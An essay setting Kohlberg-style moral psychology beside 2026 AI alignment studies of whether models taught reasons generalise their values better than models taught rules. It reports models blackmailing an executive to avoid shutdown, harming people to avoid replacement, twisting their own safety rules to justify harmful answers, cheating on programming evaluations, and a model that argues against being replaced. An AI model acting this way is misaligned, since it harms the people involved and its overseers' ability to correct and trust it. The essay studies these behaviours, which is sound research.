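People who reason better about morality behave somewhat better on average. But there is little direct evidence for the further claim that someone who grasps a principle applies it in more settings than someone who has only internalised a rule.

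The most suggestive evidence comes from comparing two experiments. Kohlberg's college students cheated less if they reasoned from principle. In another experiment, described in Encyclopedia.com's article, an experimenter ordered people to give a victim increasingly strong electric shocks, and 75 per cent of those who reasoned from principle refused, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. A concern for what people owe one another would explain both results, whereas a habit of doing what experimenters expect would explain only the honesty. But the comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that the same person would both stay honest and refuse. Both results also rest on Kohlberg's older, more lenient scoring.

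The claim is hard to test, partly because few people count as principled under his stricter scoring. Hartshorne and May observed each child in many situations, but few of the children were old enough to reason from principle. Later researchers measured people's reasoning more carefully, but often observed only one kind of behaviour. Combining careful measurement of reasoning with observation in many situations would mean secretly tempting the same adults repeatedly, which would be expensive and hard to get approved by an ethics committee.

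Such a study would also have to score conduct differently. The fifteen-year-old leaves her friend's phone alone, reads a page of her brother's diary when he asks her to check the spelling, and may open the note that seems to describe a murder. A researcher who recorded only whether she read something private would judge her inconsistent, but would judge a timid child who never touches other people's things perfectly reliable. To measure how far the girl's principle carries over to other situations, the researcher would have to decide beforehand what it requires in each case, and include cases where keeping the rule would be a mistake.

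## Do AI models taught reasons carry their values further than models taught examples or rules?

Researchers can secretly tempt an AI model as often as they like, which few ethics committees would let them do to the same adults. They can also make identical copies of a model and teach each copy differently. Nobody can do that with children, so researchers who study parents have to work out whether gentle discipline made children good or was just easier to use with children who were already good. Studies of models can avoid this problem, though their results may hold only for models.

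A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen texts, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves well, to make its answers more like those in the texts.

Developers also write documents that describe how a model should behave. In the 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the company Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give arguments for and against this preference. A model that understands why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover, as the fifteen-year-old does with her friend's phone. But values may be too vague to control a model in unfamiliar situations, in which case longer, more explicit rules would work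 better. Developers have mostly settled such questions by philosophical argument, and Li and colleagues wanted to test them.

### Examples that give reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional scenarios. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him.

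In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for training that would prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4, which they used in many of their experiments, misbehaved an average of 22 per cent of the time in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

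They then produced new examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation equally well in both sets of examples, but discussed the ethics of what it was doing more often in the new ones. Training on the new examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, so the reasons seem to have made the difference. But the most effective instructions also told the assistant to respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the new examples may have taught it caution as well.

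The researchers got a more surprising result with examples in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced the dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced the model's own misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

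Advice that discussed ethics wasn't enough by itself, however. A model produced the final advice by rewriting each answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, nearly as high as with no extra training. The quality of the reasons therefore mattered a great deal, although "quality" here means agreement with the constitution.

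Kutasov and colleagues also published a sample of the model's reasoning about Kyle after this training. The model rejected blackmail, then rejected the milder plan of telling the company's leaders about his affair, which it called gossip with no legitimate connection to the decision. Someone who grasped the principle about disclosure would reason like this, but a single sample can't show how often the model did.

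Training a model on cases that resemble a test can also make the test less useful. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic hadn't trained on cases like those in the test. Likewise, parents who drill their daughter on a separate rule for each private thing would learn little by testing her on those same things.

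More varied training helped even when the variety seemed irrelevant. The researchers added descriptions of software tools to some training conversations, although the assistant never needed the tools. The model then improved faster on the blackmail test and similar tests, in which it acted on its own.

### Reciting the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

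A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, like a child who says it's wrong to read other people's diaries but reads them anyway. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different sets of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about their values, and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing" the documents. But some models were trained on far more text than others, and the extra training could have improved their recall and their conduct independently.

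The researchers also found that the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. They take this to mean that a model trained to be Claude has not fully taken on Claude's character. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a girl might say that a good sister leaves diaries alone, but that she herself sees no harm in reading them.

### The same examples, different values

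Li and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested more directly whether an explanation changes what a model learns from examples. They gave one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, documents that attributed a liking for certain cheeses to valuing affordable things, and gave another copy documents that attributed it to a preference for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie and expressed other similar tastes.

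The two copies generalized differently to subjects the conversations never mentioned. The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper art, fashion and transport. The other took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had less effect, so the explanation and the examples worked best together.

The cheese conversations were consistent with more than one value, just as the girl's four lessons were consistent with more than one principle, and the documents determined which value the model learned. This is good evidence that an explanation can change how a learner generalises, but not that the learner understands anything, because neither explanation was the real reason for preferring cream cheese. A girl could just as easily be taught a false reason, such as that diaries are private because they are expensive.

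Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, an AI doing harm to protect itself. They wrote a document about why an AI shouldn't do this, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They taught it to two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that put it into practice. Finally, they tested whether each model would harm people or a company to avoid being replaced.

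| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped most when there were few conversations. When the researchers greatly increased the number of conversations with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did nearly as well without the documents, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. Training on the explanatory documents first may therefore let a model learn from far fewer examples without improving its final behavior, though a harder test might still reveal a difference.

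### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

To compare rules with reasons, Li and colleagues wrote three documents around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many subrules. The second and third documents were equally long, and the researchers gave the models the same amount of training on each document.

Both additions made the models behave better in unfamiliar situations. The researchers also counted how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm, which they call policy misuse.

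| Document | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons seem particularly good at stopping a model from twisting its rules. This makes sense, because someone who knows what harm a rule is meant to prevent will find it harder to pretend that the rule permits it. But subrules helped too, so parents who keep adding clauses to a rule about private things are doing something useful, even if the list is never complete.

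One could also prevent a model from twisting its rules by having a separate program apply them. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program that compares actions by the values they violate, starting with the most important. In its example, protecting life has priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. If leaving the folded note shut endangers a life and opening it only violates privacy, the program recommends opening it. This exception follows from the ranking, so nobody has to write it into the privacy rule.

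But somebody first has to tell the program that leaving the note unopened endangers a life, and recognising that danger is the hard part for the girl. Drechsler and Plump admit that their program can make a formally correct but inappropriate decision if it receives a wrong description of the situation. It may be possible to write their ranking of values as rules, but applying it still takes judgement.

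### A reason or a wider rule

A stated reason may help a model through a more mundane mechanism than understanding. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this with a trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other things, such as what present to give someone.

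| What the mathematics examples contained | Boxed answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers and an irrelevant sentence | 62.5% |
| Boxed answers and the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The irrelevant sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why it helped so much. Other irrelevant sentences helped less, and the least effective produced 21.5 per cent. Researchers who compare examples with and without reasons should therefore also test examples with an added sentence that gives no reason.

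The sentence about boxes doesn't really give a reason either. It states a general policy without saying what is good about boxes, as if a girl's parents had changed "don't read diaries" to "don't read private things". The model may simply have written the sentence and then continued in a way that fitted it. When the researchers put the sentence at the start of a response, the model became more likely to box its answer.

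In other experiments, which are closer to teaching a reason, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B either on practical advice that mentioned animal suffering or on advice that replaced this concern with ordinary practical considerations. The model trained on the first kind of advice showed more concern for animals in new conversations. It still answered programming questions normally, so it hadn't learned to bring up animals everywhere.

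Reasons also strengthened a bad trait in another experiment, where de la Fuente and Conmy trained the model to treat its own continued operation as valuable. The model argued hardest against being replaced when its training examples had stated this motive most explicitly. In one test, a user repeatedly asked for a short note about a change of accounts, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running. A model can therefore carry a bad reason into new situations as readily as a good one, like the man who has fully accepted that he must avenge his brother.

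### When training rewards breaking the rules

Developers can accidentally reward a model for breaking the rules they have taught it, which parents seldom do with a child. This can happen when a program that scores the model's code gives full marks for cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded rule-breaking deliberately. Khursheed and Morris work at MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, and Roger works at Anthropic.

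Researchers taught OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, among them to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. One version of the constitution gave no reason for the rules, another told the model to follow them because the constitution said so, and another based them on American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment the reward was for answering harmful requests presented in a particular way, and in another it was for cheating on programming tasks.

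Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests. Halfway through, it did so for 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the models that had learned the constitution. By the end, the rate for those models was nearly as high as the original's. A model taught a constitution without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution in other conversations, their rate of harmful answers still reached 65 per cent.

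The motivation for the rules made little difference. Models became about equally harmful whichever version of the constitution they had learned. The researchers tested two versions on programming tasks, and neither prevented cheating.

The models that had learned the constitution still cited its rules while breaking them. In 92 per cent of the cases where they gave a harmful answer, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The original model argued this way in only 34 per cent of such cases, and often gave no justification. The pupils who out-argued their teacher about cheating did something similar. Learning the rules hadn't stopped the models from giving harmful answers, and it had given them more arguments to justify those answers.

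This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that reasons prevent policy misuse, but Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules, and Khursheed and colleagues gave a poor reason for the rule against harm. Their reason was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That isn't what makes harm wrong, and it gives a model no reason to refuse a harmful request that would never damage America's reputation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that had learned what is bad about harm would have held out for longer. The researchers also used only one original model and taught it each constitution only once.

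The training that rewarded cheating at programming did the most damage to the models' conduct in programming, but their conduct elsewhere partly held up. On short written tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model after this training.

### Whether the lessons last

Later training can also erode values without opposing them. De la Fuente and Conmy took two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had trained not to protect themselves by harming people, and fine-tuned them on ordinary, harmless questions. At its worst, the model trained only on conversations lost 88 per cent of its improvement. The one trained first on the explanatory documents lost 39 per cent. This is some evidence for teaching reasons, but it comes from a single run.

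Other researchers disagree about how well such lessons last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived further training, though the further training also rewarded harmless conduct. Khursheed and colleagues report that some effects in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* disappeared when the developers then trained the models' general abilities. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and notes weaker effects when a model has to resist active pressure. According to Khursheed and colleagues, that study found that a small proportion of conflicting examples could erase the lessons.

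### Generalising too widely

Models can generalise too much as well as too little. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that a model can learn a general character from a narrow set of examples, even when nobody intended to teach one.

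How a model interprets its conduct seems to affect how far that conduct spreads. Training that rewards cheating can cause emergent misalignment, but the misalignment doesn't spread if the model's instructions during training say that cheating is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a study from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to achieve the same protection in advance by giving models documents that described cheating as acceptable before rewarding them for it.

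The models then spoke favourably of cheating, but still became broadly misaligned when they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations but do not easily replace old ones, such as the association between cheating and being bad. This may be why documents worked so well with cheese, where there was little to replace. The result also means that a model's answers to questions about its values can be a poor guide to how it will generalise from later training.

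Training a model on a good value can have bad side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, the Canadian institute Mila and elsewhere, tried to predict such effects. They fine-tuned four Olmo-3 and Qwen-3 models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and tested each fine-tuned model on 66 values.

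Suppose a model acts in line with honesty in a proportion *a* of test cases before it learns another value, such as kindness, and in a proportion *a′* afterwards. The effect of learning kindness on honesty is then

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a; otherwise (a′ − a) / a

If the proportion rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the model has closed half of the gap to 100 per cent, so G is 0.5. If the proportion falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the model has lost half of its initial honesty, so G is −0.5.

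The researchers compared the activity inside a model when it produced answers that followed a value and when it produced answers that went against it. Values with similar patterns of activity tended to strengthen each other, and this similarity had a correlation of 0.45 with G. Similarity in the wording of the values' descriptions, as measured by a program, had a correlation of only 0.05 with G.

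So a developer can't tell from the wording of a constitution what a model will learn from it. This result counts less against principles than it may seem to, because a person thinking about what honesty and kindness require might predict more than a program that compares sentences. Comparing examples of the values in action also worked much better than comparing descriptions, even with a similar program. A particularist like Dancy would expect this, since he thinks people learn what a value involves from cases.

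Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of Qwen-3-8B on different sets of six values, then made each copy continue an answer that began by contradicting those values. Copies whose values had more similar patterns of activity inside the model returned to them more reliably, with a correlation of 0.43. This is a little like integrated regulation, in which a person has brought her values into agreement, but similar values aren't necessarily good ones.

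### Talking at stage 6

Models sound more mature than most people when asked about moral dilemmas. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, and used other AI models to score the answers by Kohlberg's stages. Of more than 600 answers, 86 per cent were scored at stages 5 and 6, and only 10 per cent at stage 4, where the researchers place about half of human adults. Even the smallest model mostly gave answers at the highest stages, and asking models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

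Kasat and colleagues suspect the models of "moral ventriloquism", meaning they have learned to talk like people with mature judgement without having it. That is plausible, since developers reward models for answers that sound fair and considerate. The researchers concede that their argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages describe much the same kind of talk that developers reward. A high score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has mature judgement or only imitates it.

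Their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. Each model scored at nearly the same stage on all six dilemmas, and they take this as a sign that the models weren't responding to the differences between the dilemmas. But a person who thought carefully about all six could also score at stage 5 every time, using different reasoning for each.

They also found that some models gave a high-stage justification for a choice that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Such a mismatch would be a good reason to doubt the justification. But as with Heinz's theft, the choice alone doesn't reveal a stage. Varying the details of a dilemma, as with the girl and a published diary, would be more informative.

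### Where the comparison with children fails

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult one. Drechsler and Plump point out that developers have mostly given their models broad knowledge and abilities first, and left most of the training in how to behave until later. Children, by contrast, start learning how to behave long before they can follow an argument about it.

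Burnyeat's learner needs practice before an explanation can help him, but Li and colleagues' models were given the explanation before the examples, and it helped. They could use it because they had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Experiments on such models can therefore address only part of the puzzle about habit and reason. They can show what an explanation adds for a learner who can follow it, but not how a child who has only practised sharing comes to be able to follow it.

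Models also differ from children in that they have learned to continue stories about many characters, while a child develops a single character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that it treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AIs that behave badly or well, and found that text about AI in the training data contributed to the models' misconduct. Children learn from stories too, but they don't usually read thousands of stories about badly behaved children before anyone teaches them how to behave.

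The comparison is weakest for motive. Psychologists can ask whether a girl leaves the diary shut from fear, guilt or respect for her brother, because she could have any of these motives. Researchers can tell a model that nobody is watching, but they would still need to find out whether its training had given it anything like a fear of being caught. Kutasov and colleagues' best training made the model write about ethics and behave better, but they switched off its private reasoning in those examples. The model learned to write an explanation for the user, and the experiments don't establish that this explanation motivated its behavior.
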